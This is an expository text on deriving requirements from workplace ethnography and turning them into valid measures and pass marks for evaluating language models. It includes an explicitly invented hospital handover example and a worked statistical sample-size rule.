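Viller and Sommerville (2000), in *Ethnographically informed analysis for software engineers*, tried to create a repeatable way to turn workplace observations into requirements. Their method, Coherence, is for requirements engineers with no training in sociology. They turned themes that kept recurring in ethnographic studies of control rooms, banks and other workplaces into questions for an engineer to ask.

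The questions fall under three viewpoints and four concerns. A viewpoint is a partial account of the workplace from one angle, and a concern is an issue the engineer considers from every viewpoint. For each viewpoint and concern, the table gives one of the focus questions, shortened, with an example from the London study.

| Theme | Kind | A focus question | Example from the control room |
|---|---|---|---|
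| Distributed coordination | Viewpoint | How does one person's work take account of others? | The assistant checks a strip before the controller needs it |
| Plans and procedures | Viewpoint | When do people get round the procedures? | A controller briefly puts two aircraft on conflicting paths to deal with a problem elsewhere |
| Awareness of work | Viewpoint | How does the layout of the room help people work together? | Teams for neighbouring sectors sit side by side and can see each other's racks |
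| Paperwork and computer work | Concern | Do the documents show others what stage the work has reached? | A strip moves down the rack as its aircraft approaches |
| Skill and the use of local knowledge | Concern | What everyday skills do people use to get the work done? | Assistants recognise a regular flight that has the wrong destination |
| Spatial and temporal organisation | Concern | Does any information go out of date? | Strips printed about two hours ahead give early warning, and later ones replace them |
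| Organisational memory | Concern | How well do formal records match the way people work? | Viller and Sommerville judged this concern neither clearly relevant nor irrelevant |

The engineer first decides which concerns apply by turning each concern's questions into yes-or-no questions. "How do people use local knowledge?" becomes "Do people use local knowledge?" If most of the answers for a concern are no, the engineer can drop it. For each remaining concern, the engineer describes the relevant features of the workplace in ordinary prose and derives requirements from the description.

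For example, controllers in different roles wrote on the strips in different colours, so anyone could see who had made a change. Viller and Sommerville turned this into a requirement that the system identify the person who made each annotation, which preserves the purpose of the coloured pens without requiring colour. Under the same concern, they noted that controllers raised a strip slightly in the rack to show that a flight was unusual, which led to a requirement that the system let controllers mark such flights. They also noted that a controller starting a shift might look over a colleague's shoulder for up to ten minutes to understand the situation, so they required the system to show a sector's present and future workload at a glance.

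The engineer then looks at the workplace from each viewpoint, derives further requirements and checks them against the requirements from the concerns. Finally, the engineer redraws the findings in a standard notation that software engineers already use. One diagram shows a controller telling a pilot to change height, the pilot acknowledging, and the controller writing the change on the strip. Almost every instance in the field notes differed slightly from this pattern. Viller and Sommerville acknowledge a tension between giving designers a usable abstraction and preserving the detail.

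The most surprising result of the original study was that sorting should not be automatic, but none of the six requirements that Viller and Sommerville spell out in this example forbids automatic sorting. They give the results for only one concern and one viewpoint, so the full analysis may have included that requirement. Still, an engineer who asks "What everyday skills do people use?" will arrive at it only by watching closely enough to see that putting a strip in a rack is a skill. Viller and Sommerville say that the viewpoints are no substitute for observation, and they do not claim that their list is complete.

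The example is also a weak test of whether other people could repeat the step, because Viller and Sommerville applied Coherence to existing notes from a workplace their group already knew well. Their earlier companion paper, *Social analysis in the requirements engineering process*, reports that nobody else had used Coherence in a real development project.

### Time, skill and generality

The Lancaster researchers list several practical objections to using ethnography for requirements. The most obvious is the time it takes, and the quick and dirty studies described earlier are one answer. Goguen and Linde propose another, which is to find the problem areas with other techniques first and then use ethnography only on those. Sommerville and colleagues object that a conventional first analysis is liable to miss the places where ethnography would help. In the control room, for instance, nobody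 would have listed putting strips in a rack as a problem.

Another objection is that the results depend on the fieldworker. The notes from the London study became harder for others to use as the ethnographer learned the job. On the first visit, the ethnographer described a controller writing a new height on a strip in red and noted where the strip was in the rack. Later notes about a similar event consist almost entirely of the radio conversation, followed by the words "Writes it on strip". The engineers got most of their information by questioning the ethnographer in meetings, so they would have lost much of it if that person had left. Coherence makes engineers less dependent on one person's notes, but Viller and Sommerville concede that engineers must then learn to understand a workplace from the method's documentation.

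General lessons are also hard to draw from a detailed study of one place. The recurring themes in Coherence help an engineer decide where to look, but they don't determine what the requirement will be. The group also had less success with the method among software engineers, whose work is more loosely organised than air traffic control. Sommerville and colleagues restrict the rule against adjustable displays to systems in which several people have to read the same display, and accept that someone who works alone may well need to adjust a program. A deployer who borrows a requirement from another workplace therefore needs to know the reason for it and check that the same reason applies.

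### Dourish's objection to lists of implications

Paul Dourish, who studies how people use computers, objects to the aim of turning observations into requirements. In *Implications for Design* (2006), he found that ethnographic papers in his field usually ended with a section of that name, often a short list of bullet points. Reviewers tended to mark down papers without one. Dourish argues that this treats the ethnographer as someone who collects facts and brings them back to the designers. In his view, the main value of the work is the analysis that connects the observations and explains why people act as they do.

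The flight strips illustrate his point. "Do not sort the strips" is useful to someone designing electronic strips, but it gives no guidance to someone who wants to replace the strips with a spoken summary. The explanation behind it, that controllers build a mental picture of the airspace by handling the strips, would help both designers.

A list of requirements also assumes that someone will build the system. Dourish notes that a study's best outcome may be advice not to build something, and that people will adapt any technology to their own purposes after it arrives. He gives the example of Daniel Miller and Don Slater's study of internet use in Trinidad. Many Trinidadians had emigrated, and their families used the internet to keep up the contact that they considered part of being Trinidadian. The study's main contribution was to challenge the idea that life online is separate from ordinary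 life, and that contribution is hard to express as a list of features.

*Responsibilities and Implications* (Dourish, 2007) argues that ethnography is useful to designers, in reply to some readers who took Dourish to mean the opposite. It gives examples from research on computers that respond to emotion, where designers often treated an emotion as a private state that a machine could detect. Dourish draws on Catherine Lutz's fieldwork on Ifaluk, a Pacific atoll where people regarded justifiable anger as a way of upholding social order. Adults warned children not to play too noisily near their elders in case they provoked this anger. In this account, people produce emotion together, according to shared ideas of what a situation calls for. Lutz made no recommendations about technology, but her work casts doubt on the basic idea of a stress detector, which a list of requirements would only have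 refined.

Dourish does not say that lists are always wrong, and he names the Lancaster air traffic work as a case where close links between ethnography and design succeeded. He also considers contextual inquiry a different activity from ethnography, aimed mainly at implications for design, so his objection hardly applies to it. And someone deciding whether to buy a model eventually needs definite statements to check it against. The practical lesson is to keep the explanation with each requirement, as the Lancaster developers were able to do when they automated the coloured border. An evaluator should also be free to report that no model suits the job.

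### How findings were lost from a system for migraine patients

Even a team with its own ethnographer can lose its fieldwork findings. *An intelligent interactive system for delivering individualized information to patients* (Buchanan, Moore and colleagues, 1995) describes a program that took a migraine patient's medical history and then explained the diagnosis and treatment. The project's fieldworkers spent 70 hours at seven sites in the Pittsburgh area observing doctors' visits with 78 neurology patients, 29 of whom had headaches. They also interviewed 12 people with migraine outside the clinic.

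People with migraine knew a great deal about it from experience, and its physiology was near the bottom of their concerns. The team and the neurologists had expected them to know little and to want textbook information about physiology and the side effects of drugs. Patients most wanted to know whether they had something like a brain tumour or a stroke. They often did not mention this fear to their doctors, so the team designed the program to address it for every user. The fieldworkers also compiled a list of 166 things that patients wanted to know. According to Buchanan and colleagues, the team tried to build the patients' priorities into the program.

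Diana Forsythe, an anthropologist on the team and a co-author of that paper, later gave a much less favourable account in *New Bottles, Old Wine* (1996). She argued that the designers' and doctors' assumptions had shaped the system despite the fieldwork. The system offered mostly biomedical information. The team meant it to empower patients, but she thought it might instead reinforce their doctors' authority.

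The description by Buchanan and colleagues suggests how this could happen. A doctor or another member of staff entered the diagnosis before the patient used the explanation part of the program. One goal of the program's text was to make the patient believe that the diagnosis was migraine, so it listed the typical symptoms and pointed out which ones the patient had reported. The fieldwork had found that patients were afraid of having something worse. In the program, this finding became a requirement to reassure them, which assumes that the doctor is right. Yet Buchanan and colleagues describe migraine as difficult to diagnose and note that no laboratory test separates it from several other kinds of headache. A list of symptoms that should send patients back to the doctor might have served a misdiagnosed patient better.

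This could happen without anyone ignoring the fieldwork. The patients' question was in the notes and the program included an answer, so a check that every finding had a matching feature would have passed. A better check would be to show the written requirement to the people whose concern it should express and ask whether it is what they meant.

### Comparisons of elicitation techniques

These cases show what fieldwork can contribute, but not whether another technique would have done as well for less money. *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Davis, Dieste and colleagues, 2006) reviews experiments on elicitation, the general term for getting information about requirements from people. It concludes that interviews, preferably structured ones, were among the most effective techniques. Several others that textbooks often recommend, such as sorting cards into groups or thinking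 aloud, tended to do worse. The analyst's experience did not seem to make much difference. Most of the studies had not been replicated, so Davis and colleagues called their findings preliminary.

Dieste and Juristo extended this work in *Systematic Review and Aggregation of Empirical Studies on Elicitation Techniques* (2011). From 564 publications, they selected 26, which contained 30 empirical studies. These studies covered 43 techniques and measured success in 50 ways, so the results were too varied for a standard statistical meta-analysis. Dieste and Juristo used other methods to draw 17 conclusions, none of which concerns observation in the field. The conclusions cover only interviews, card sorting, laddering (a series of questions that leads from one idea to more general or more specific ones) and protocol analysis, in which an analyst studies what people say as they think aloud during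 a task.

The reviews therefore give deployers a reason to choose structured interviews over card sorting, but they do not show whether an interview is better or worse than spending a day beside someone doing the job. The finding about experience also does not resolve the concern about fieldworkers' skill, because an interviewer with a set list of questions relies less on what she notices herself.

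The result of any such comparison would depend on the measure. If an experimenter counted requirements, an interviewer could score well by listing many features that controllers would like, while the rule against sorting strips would add only one to an ethnographer's total. A fairer test would have separate teams study the same workplace with different techniques, build a prototype from each set of requirements, and record the mistakes people made using each one.

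## Turning requirements into measures and pass marks

Viller and Sommerville's requirement that a system identify whoever wrote each annotation is easy to test, because a tester can make an annotation and look for the name. Requirements for language models are often harder to test, because they concern qualities such as whether a letter is clear or whether staff rely on the model too much. Clarity and over-reliance are constructs, which nobody can observe directly and someone has to define before measuring. The evaluator then needs an indicator, which is an observable sign of the construct, and a pass mark, which is the level the model must reach on that indicator to be fit for the use. A requirement that has both is called a criterion.

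Any of these choices can be poor, so evaluators need ways to check validity, the degree to which a measurement supports the conclusion people draw from it.

### From a broad idea to a score

Political scientists had the same difficulty with democracy long before anyone tested a language model. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, describe four levels between an idea and a number:

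- The broad concept, which they call the background concept, is the whole range of meanings that people attach to a word such as "democracy".
- The defined concept, or systematized concept, is the particular meaning that a researcher adopts and spells out.
- Indicators are the procedures for scoring cases, such as a rule for deciding whether a country held free elections.
- Scores are the results for particular cases. They can be numbers or categories.

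Researchers work down these levels and then back up, because an odd score may show that the indicator or the definition needs changing. For Adcock and Collier, a measurement is valid when the scores can meaningfully be interpreted in terms of the defined concept. They treat disagreement about the definition as a separate matter. Checking the scores cannot settle, for example, whether democracy requires economic equality.

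*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applies these levels to generative AI. Its main example is a team that wants to know how much of a model's output demeans social groups. The broad concept covers every group and every idea of what is demeaning. The team narrows it by choosing certain groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and by listing patterns of language that researchers associate with demeaning text, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. It then counts the patterns in each output and adds up the counts. It matters who does the counting, because sociolinguists may be better at recognising the patterns, members of the groups have relevant experience, and crowdworkers probably cost least but may need more training.

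Unlike Adcock and Collier, Wallach and colleagues put the choice of what to count into the definition, and reserve the third level for the tools that do the counting, such as guidelines for annotators. They do this because users, policymakers and people from the affected groups can argue about a written definition, but few of them can argue about a scoring program. They think that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the broad concept to a test without defining the concept. Benchmarks of mathematical reasoning, for instance, are based on different ideas of what it is, and few include an explicit definition.

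Fieldwork contributes most at the second level. A manager might define a clear letter as one with short sentences, but someone who has watched patients read letters might define it as one that tells patients what to do next.

A test needs more than a definition of the quality. Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024), in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, write every measurement task in the form "measure the amount of a concept in instances from a population", and they want evaluators to define all four parts with equal care. Suppose a company wants to know how often its search assistant produces stereotypes in ordinary use, but tests it with prompts from people trying to provoke them. Even if the company defines stereotypes well and counts them correctly, it will greatly overestimate the problem because the prompts come from the wrong population.

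### Errors at each level and the checks that catch them

Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of validity check, and the table gives a problem that each might reveal in the measure of demeaning text.

| Check | Question | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the definition and the scores look reasonable? | A colleague notices that the list of patterns has no common slurs |
| Content validity | Does the definition cover the concept, and does the indicator cover the definition? | People with disabilities point out that the list omits calling them "inspirational" |
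| Convergent validity | Do the scores agree with other sound measures of the same thing? | A program trained to find the same patterns gives very different counts |
| Discriminant validity | Do the scores differ from measures of other things? | The counts simply follow how hostile the text is |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the scores fit what people already know? | Users often complain about demeaning text, but the counts show no link with complaints |
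| Predictive validity | Do the scores predict related facts that the indicator leaves out? | The counts do not predict whether the user's prompt mentioned one of the groups |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the scores? | A filter based on them blocks advice to group members about their own lives |

When the definition is flawed, the most useful check is usually content validity, which largely means showing the definition to people who know the subject. This is similar to the earlier suggestion of taking a written requirement back to the migraine patients whose fear it was meant to express.

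An indicator can omit part of a good definition or measure something outside it. Adcock and Collier give an example of each. Several scholars of democracy included universal suffrage in their definitions, but their indicators covered only whether men could vote. Another scholar measured political competition by the share of votes that went to parties other than the largest, and critics objected that this partly measured how many parties a country had.

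*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses a more harmful case from American health care. Hospitals used software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex illnesses. The software was supposed to find the patients with the greatest need for care, but it predicted the cost of their care instead. Cost also depends on access to care, and Black patients had received less care than white patients with similar needs. Only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black, a smaller share than racial differences in health would suggest. Black and white patients with similar predicted costs also differed in health. The first finding is a failure of discriminant validity and the second of predictive validity. Someone who asked what else affects a patient's costs could have found the problem before the model produced any scores.

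Two measures may agree because they share a mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Jacobs and Wallach note that one tool for predicting whether defendants will commit another crime treats an arrest as a sign of a crime. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that do the same, but all of them would miss crimes that didn't lead to an arrest and count false arrests as crimes.

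In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran convergent and discriminant checks using 56 benchmarks and 53 models. Two benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank the models in a similar order, but bias benchmarks often did not. Accuracy on BBQ, a well-known bias benchmark, correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. In a typical BBQ item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that there is not enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and the accuracy score does not distinguish between the two. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, so a deployer who uses it to check a requirement about bias may be checking the model's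 reasoning instead.

Desai and colleagues also compared benchmarks that use a model-based judge, meaning a language model that grades the answers, with all the others. Sharing such a judge predicted similar rankings better than sharing a subject did. The researchers caution that weak agreement among safety benchmarks may arise because the concepts have several sides, rather than because the tests are bad. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, as the makers of the tests for harmless requests expected.

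The last source of error is the scoring itself. A measure is reliable if repeating it gives similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with 26 years of experience whose effectiveness score rose from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next, a change his teaching is unlikely to explain. A reliable measure can still be wrong. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark may produce the same score every time while missing much of what it should cover. Poor sampling is one cause. The survey cites Andrew Bean and others' *Measuring What Matters* (2025), a review in which 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience samples, meaning items chosen because they were easy to obtain.

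### Context specification

Most deployers do not employ specialists in this work. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a process that an organisation can follow to find out what an evaluation should measure before choosing any tests.

The team starts with inputs that include what the system is for, how the organisation works now, which rules apply, and who will decide about the system, use it or be affected by it. The team then collects people's concerns, groups and rewrites them as defined constructs, and works out how the system's behaviour could lead to the outcomes people care about. Holmes and colleagues call such a path from behaviour to outcome a linking mechanism.

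The main product is a document called the Context Brief. It records the people involved, the likely uses, the constraints, the decisions the evaluation must inform and what is still unknown. It also maps each concern to a construct and each construct to candidate indicators. Finally, it identifies which evidence can come from testing the system on a computer (*in silico*) and which requires watching it in use (*in situ*).

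Their example is a hypothetical, publicly owned rail operator with about 1,000 employees that wants to use AI in hiring rail operations controllers. The tool ranks applicants, and a chatbot answers questions about them. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that the example cannot replace a real deployment. The first two columns of the table follow their mapping, which does not go beyond constructs. The third column adds possible indicators, of which only those for over-reliance come from their sample brief.

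| Concern | Construct | Possible indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool save staff time or create rework? | Productivity | Hours spent per vacancy, including time spent correcting the tool |
| Do staff rely on it too much and lose skills? | Over-reliance | How often staff override a ranking, and whether they read the summary before the application |
| Does it shift liability to frontline staff? | Accountability | Whom managers hold responsible when a new controller proves unsuitable |
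| Who benefits, and who takes on new risks? | Fairness and equity | Shortlisting rates for equally qualified applicants from different groups |

The over-reliance row shows why the linking mechanism matters. In the example, recruiters have many applications and little time, and have started to trust the top of the list by default. They may rarely override a ranking because of this trust, or because the rankings are good. The operator could learn more by planting a few wrong rankings outside live hiring to see whether recruiters correct them, as with the wrong policy number in the clerks' summaries.

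Holmes and colleagues recognise that informal workarounds and time pressure seldom appear in documents, so they want teams to speak to people directly. But their process relies mostly on interviews, workshops, surveys and documents, with little observation of ordinary work. In the rail example, the closest equivalent is a mock trial in which some recruiters use the tool under realistic conditions. Beyer and Holtzblatt's example of the secretary is a reason to want more observation. According to the sample brief, the tool may select for the wrong skills and neglect the ability to manage disruption. A fieldworker who sat with controllers during a signal failure could find out what that ability involves, which a team may not be able to learn from recruiters or job descriptions.

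The process also gives the organisation no pass marks. Holmes and colleagues list thresholds as a topic for future work, and Chouldechova and colleagues say their framework offers no guidance on what decisions the measurements should inform.

### An invented example from a hospital ward

The hospital in this example, its two models and all the numbers are invented. The hospital wants a language model to draft the notes that nurses leave for the next shift. A fieldworker spends several weeks on a ward and sees that incoming nurses read only the top of each note before going to their patients. This matters most for pending tests, whose results have not come back. If the incoming nurse doesn't know a blood test is pending, she may not look for the result, and a dangerous one could go unnoticed for hours.

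| Level | On the ward |
|---|---|
| Broad concept | A good handover |
| Defined concept | The incoming nurse learns of every pending test |
| Indicator | Whether every test that the laboratory lists as pending appears in the first five lines of the note |
| Score | The share of notes that omit at least one such test from those lines |
| Pass mark | At most 1% |

Without the fieldwork, an evaluator might have checked only that the note mentions the blood test somewhere. A note that mentions it only in the last paragraph would pass, even though the nurse would never see it there.

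The hospital tries two models on 300 past cases, each with at least one pending test. Experienced nurses grade the notes out of 100 on a general rubric that covers accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone. Model A averages 92 and Model B 88. But Model A leaves a pending test out of the top lines in 12 of the 300 notes, or 4%, and Model B does so in none.

Model A therefore fails. A model with a true omission rate of 1% would produce 12 or more bad notes out of 300 in fewer than one in 10,000 trials, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If the ward produces 200 such notes a week, Model A will leave out a pending test in about eight of them.

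The rubric hides this because good marks for one quality make up for bad marks for another. If a note loses 10 of its 100 points for a missing test, 12 such notes lower Model A's average by only 0.4 points, which better prose can easily make up for. Hutchinson and colleagues' warning about putting all benefits and harms on one scale applies here, since no nurse would accept a well-written note in exchange for a missed blood test. The hospital should first look at the score for each requirement separately. The rubric may still be useful for choosing between models that have met every requirement.

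### How many cases a test needs

Model B's result does not prove that it never omits a test. It may have a small omission rate that 300 notes happened not to reveal. If the true rate is p and the notes are independent of one another, the chance of seeing no omissions in n notes is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5%:

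(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n cases without a failure is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. For 300 notes the bound is 1%, so Model B just meets the pass mark. If the true failure rate were 1%, the ward would still have about two omissions a week.

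The rule also shows how much evidence a pass mark requires. With only 100 clean notes, the upper bound would be 3%, too high to support a claim of 1%. A pass mark of 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean notes, or 15 weeks of the ward's work. If there were a single omission, the hospital would need about 470 notes, with no other omissions, to keep the upper bound at 1%.

Small tests can also reject good models. A model that omits a test in one note out of 200 has half the omission rate the pass mark allows, but if the hospital requires 300 notes without an omission, it will reject this model about 78% of the time. The hospital can reduce that risk by testing more notes and allowing a few omissions.

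This assumes that the 300 notes are independent and resemble the ward's future notes. The hospital learns less from ten notes about the same patient than from ten notes about different patients. If only 30 of the notes involve tests ordered in the last hour of a shift, finding no errors in those 30 still leaves an upper bound of nearly 10% on the error rate for such cases, which may be the ones a model overlooks.

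Fieldwork can help the hospital find out which cases it needs. For *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026), Truong, Johnson and colleagues worked with social workers who observe classrooms in American schools and use a chatbot to prepare questions for teachers. The researchers described who uses the chatbot, what a good question is, and which people and behaviours may appear in a request, and six social workers corrected the description. A language model then wrote 100 test requests from the corrected description and, for comparison, another 100 from a two-sentence summary and three examples.

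Five of six social workers preferred the requests based on the fuller description. The other requests were often about isolated incidents, such as a teacher not helping a child to open a snack bag. This does happen in classrooms, but one social worker said she would look for a larger pattern before asking a chatbot. The comparison set also left out children's "brainstate", an idea from the organisation's training that its staff often use. The preferred set covered only 23% of the possible combinations of people, observations and interpretations, and the comparison set covered 16%. Not every combination is equally common or important, but the low coverage suggests that 100 varied examples can miss much of a job.

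### How existing checks should move the pass mark

The 1% in the ward example needs a justification, ideally based on the harm from omissions that nobody catches. Suppose the hospital decides it can tolerate one undetected omission every two weeks, which is one in 400 notes, or 0.25%. If nobody on the ward would catch an omission, the model's omission rate can be no higher than 0.25%, and showing this takes about 1,200 notes with no omissions.

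But the fieldworker may have seen the senior nurse go through the laboratory's list every morning and catch three-quarters of the missing tests. Then only a quarter of the model's omissions would do harm, and the model could omit four times as many. In general:

pass mark = tolerable rate of undetected errors ÷ share of errors that the checks miss

In this case the pass mark is 0.25% ÷ 0.25 = 1%. If the check caught only half of the omissions, it would have to be 0.5%.

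The calculation depends on an estimate of how many omissions the check catches, and using the model may change that number. The senior nurse might stop going through the list once the notes seem dependable, or managers might cut her time for it as a saving. A model that passed at 1% would then no longer be good enough, even though the model itself had not changed. The check may also miss the same things as the model. If both rely on the laboratory's list, neither will find a scan that another department ordered. The hospital should therefore measure how many of the model's own omissions the check catches, and measure this again after the model has been in use for a while.

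It is also useful to compare the model with the notes nurses write now. If those notes omit a pending test 3% of the time, a model that does so 2% of the time would be an improvement, even though it fails the pass mark. The hospital might use it while looking for something better, but it should not lower the pass mark to fit the model, because the tolerable amount of harm has not changed. Hospitals and other deployers would also do well to agree on the pass mark before they see any scores, while nobody has a favourite model to defend.

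### Getting it right once and getting it right every time

A model may write a good note from a patient's record on one attempt and a bad note from the same record on the next. Most benchmarks report single-try accuracy, the share of attempts that succeed, which does not show how the failures are spread across records.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured the difference with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and those in a family differ only in details such as names or layout. The researchers gave each question to 18 models six times, then estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of a family's four questions four times.

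The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but on average they got all 16 tries right for only 85.8% of the families. The drop was much larger for lower-ranked models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind the leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a single try, and 29.4 points behind when every try had to succeed (63.0% against 92.4%). Scores fall under the stricter measure because one wrong answer is enough to fail. If a model gets a question right in five runs out of six, its single-try accuracy is 83%, but the chance that four of those six runs, picked at random, are all correct is only one in three.

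If failures were completely random, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 tries in a row right only about 61% of the time. The best models did better because some of their failures came from questions they nearly always got wrong. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed on all six runs, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

These percentages do not apply to handover notes. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading images. They also did not ask people to answer the same questions repeatedly, so the study did not measure how consistently people answer. The ward can still use their method of running each case several times and changing details that should not matter, such as the order of entries in the record.

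Model A's 12 omissions could have come from 12 records that it always gets wrong, perhaps because they use an unusual abbreviation. The hospital could then have a nurse write the notes for such patients. If the omissions instead fall on different records each run, the hospital couldn't do this, and a patient with a test pending through ten handovers would have about a one in three chance of at least one note that omits it. Running the model repeatedly on the same records can show which is happening, but it doesn't replace testing more records. Four runs on 300 records do not produce 1,200 independent notes, so the rule of three still has to use 300.

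### Which requirements need people at work

An evaluator can check the ward's criterion without a nurse present by comparing the notes with the laboratory's list. Other requirements concern what people do with the notes. The linking mechanisms from context specification help to separate these two kinds of requirement. If the model's output leads to harm through someone's behaviour, testing the output covers only the first part of that process.

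| Requirement | What outputs alone can show | What requires people at work |
|---|---|---|
| Every pending test appears at the top of the note | Whether the test is in the first five lines | Whether nurses still read those lines once a model writes them |
| The note contains no invented tests | Whether each test is in the record | Whether a nurse questions an entry that looks odd |
| Recruiters do not rely too much on a ranking | How often the ranking is wrong | Whether recruiters notice a wrong ranking when they are busy |
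| The tool saves time | How long the output is | How long the whole job takes, including corrections |

Tests of outputs can come first, since finding that a model puts pending tests in the wrong place does not require a trial on a ward. But passing them is little evidence that the model meets the requirements in the right-hand column, as Bean and colleagues' medical study showed. Testing those requirements takes a simulation with real staff or a field trial.

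The fieldworker's observations can also go out of date. The requirement about the top five lines is based on how nurses read notes written by colleagues. They may read a model's notes more carefully because they distrust the model, or rely on the top lines even more because those lines have always been complete. Either change could make five lines the wrong rule.

### Requirements that resist measurement

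Some failures are too rare to test for. If a mistake could kill a patient, the hospital may want it to happen in fewer than one note in 100,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 300,000 notes without the mistake, or almost 29 years of the ward's work. It is better to design the system so that the mistake is impossible or harmless. Ordinary software could copy the pending tests from the laboratory's list to the top of the note and leave the model to write the rest. The requirement then becomes a condition on the system, which a tester can check just as they would check the name on an annotation.

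Other effects appear too slowly to measure in time. The rail operator's managers ask whether recruiters will lose skills, but a loss could take years to show, and the decision to buy may be due next month. An early sign, such as how well recruiters rank applicants on a day without the tool, is better than nothing, but nobody will know how well it predicts the eventual loss until that loss has happened somewhere.

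Fairness is hard to measure because people hold different and sometimes incompatible ideas of it. Jacobs and Wallach call it an essentially contested construct for this reason. They argue that many disputes about which fairness measure is right are really about values, and that the mathematics makes these disputes harder to follow for the people most affected. The rail operator could compare shortlisting rates for all applicants, or only for equally qualified ones, and the same tool might pass one test and fail the other. Validity checks can't settle which test is right, so the operator has to decide which idea of fairness it is applying, say so, and let applicants and staff object.

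Experienced people also recognise some qualities that no formula captures well. The social workers in Truong and colleagues' study found the writing in one set of requests much closer to their own, partly because it suggested reflection with a teacher, while the other set tended to prescribe solutions. An automatic measure of style showed no such difference. Only six people took part, and each saw five requests from each set, but the result is a reason not to replace a judgement with a number just because the number is easier to get.

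A judgement can serve as an indicator if the evaluator collects it carefully. Adcock and Collier count qualitative classification as measurement, subject to the same questions about validity. Two senior nurses could read each note separately and say whether they would start a shift with it. If they often disagree, the hospital needs to find out why before it sets a pass mark, because one may have noticed something the requirement leaves out.

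A few requirements will still have no usable indicator, and they may be overlooked in the decision because the table of results has no row for them. The hospital could list each one as untested among the uncertainties in the Context Brief, and name someone on the ward to watch for problems, with the authority to stop using the model.

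## Who writes the criteria, and how they change once outputs are seen

In the ward example, a fieldworker's observations determined what the hospital tested. Many teams have no fieldworker, so they write the criteria themselves or ask experts, future users or a language model to do it. They also often read some of the model's outputs first. Both choices affect which requirements the criteria cover.

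### Criteria from experts, lay users and language models

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria written by experts, lay people and language models. The experts were five dietitians and five mathematics teachers. The ten lay people had once had help from a dietitian or a tutor, and the five models dated from 2024. Each person and model worked on three requests in one field, such as a question about a breakfast cereal or a request for a hint on a half-solved equation. They first wrote criteria after reading only the request, then revised or added to them after reading three answers from different models.

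The table gives a criterion from each group for the cereal question, shortened, and the role that Szymanski and colleagues propose for the group.

| Author | Example | Usual contribution | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Recommend cereals with under 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein | Professional standards that the request doesn't mention | Write criteria before seeing outputs, and review outputs later if the budget allows |
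| Lay users | List every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | Plain language, layout and practical use | Write criteria while trying out the product in usability tests |
| Language models | Assess the possible effect of the added sugar in detail | General checks that largely repeat the request | Before any outputs exist, write basic checks and help people word their own criteria |

Before seeing any answers, the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria each about follow-up questions, such as ones about a person's dietary history. The lay users and the models wrote none at that stage. The difference could matter a lot because people in Bean and colleagues' medical study often left out information the model needed.

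The experts noticed other things once they had read the answers. The dietitians had written no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand, but they then added an average of 4.2 each. They also added criteria to correct mistakes, such as one ruling out diets that an answer had recommended and a dietitian considered potentially harmful. The models did not add criteria about missing or wrong content, and some of their criteria contradicted the experts'. One model's criterion required an answer to explain how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index, while a dietitian's required answers to avoid the term "glycaemic index". A teacher's criterion required a hint to stop after the first step, but a model's required the remaining steps too.

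All three groups also wrote criteria that described features the answers already had. After seeing an answer that began by saying the product was a poor choice, a dietitian required answers to say this right away. The rule may be a good one, but she might not have thought of it if the answer had been arranged differently. Szymanski and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training data. They therefore want experts to write their criteria before seeing any outputs.

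Nobody has tried this staged workflow in a real project, and the study did not test whether any group's criteria led to more reliable scores. The models received a single plain instruction, so newer models with better instructions may write more specific criteria. The experts wrote their criteria in video interviews, away from clients and pupils, so they had to describe their work from memory.

### A team that built a teaching-advice chatbot

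A second study followed what happened to experts' knowledge over a whole project. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), by Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, reports a 12-week ethnography at a private American university. From June to August 2025, one of the researchers joined three developers who were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching, and spent 70.8 hours observing their meetings, workshops and other work. The project's experts were consultants from the university's teaching centre, which already gave such advice in person.

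The developers first wanted recordings of real consultations, which the centre held every day, to train the chatbot and to compare with its answers. But recording them would have required the lecturers' consent, might have put some lecturers off, and could have damaged the trust the service relied on, so the team gave up the idea. It recorded four staged consultations instead, but the transcripts were full of filler words and did not read like a typed chat.

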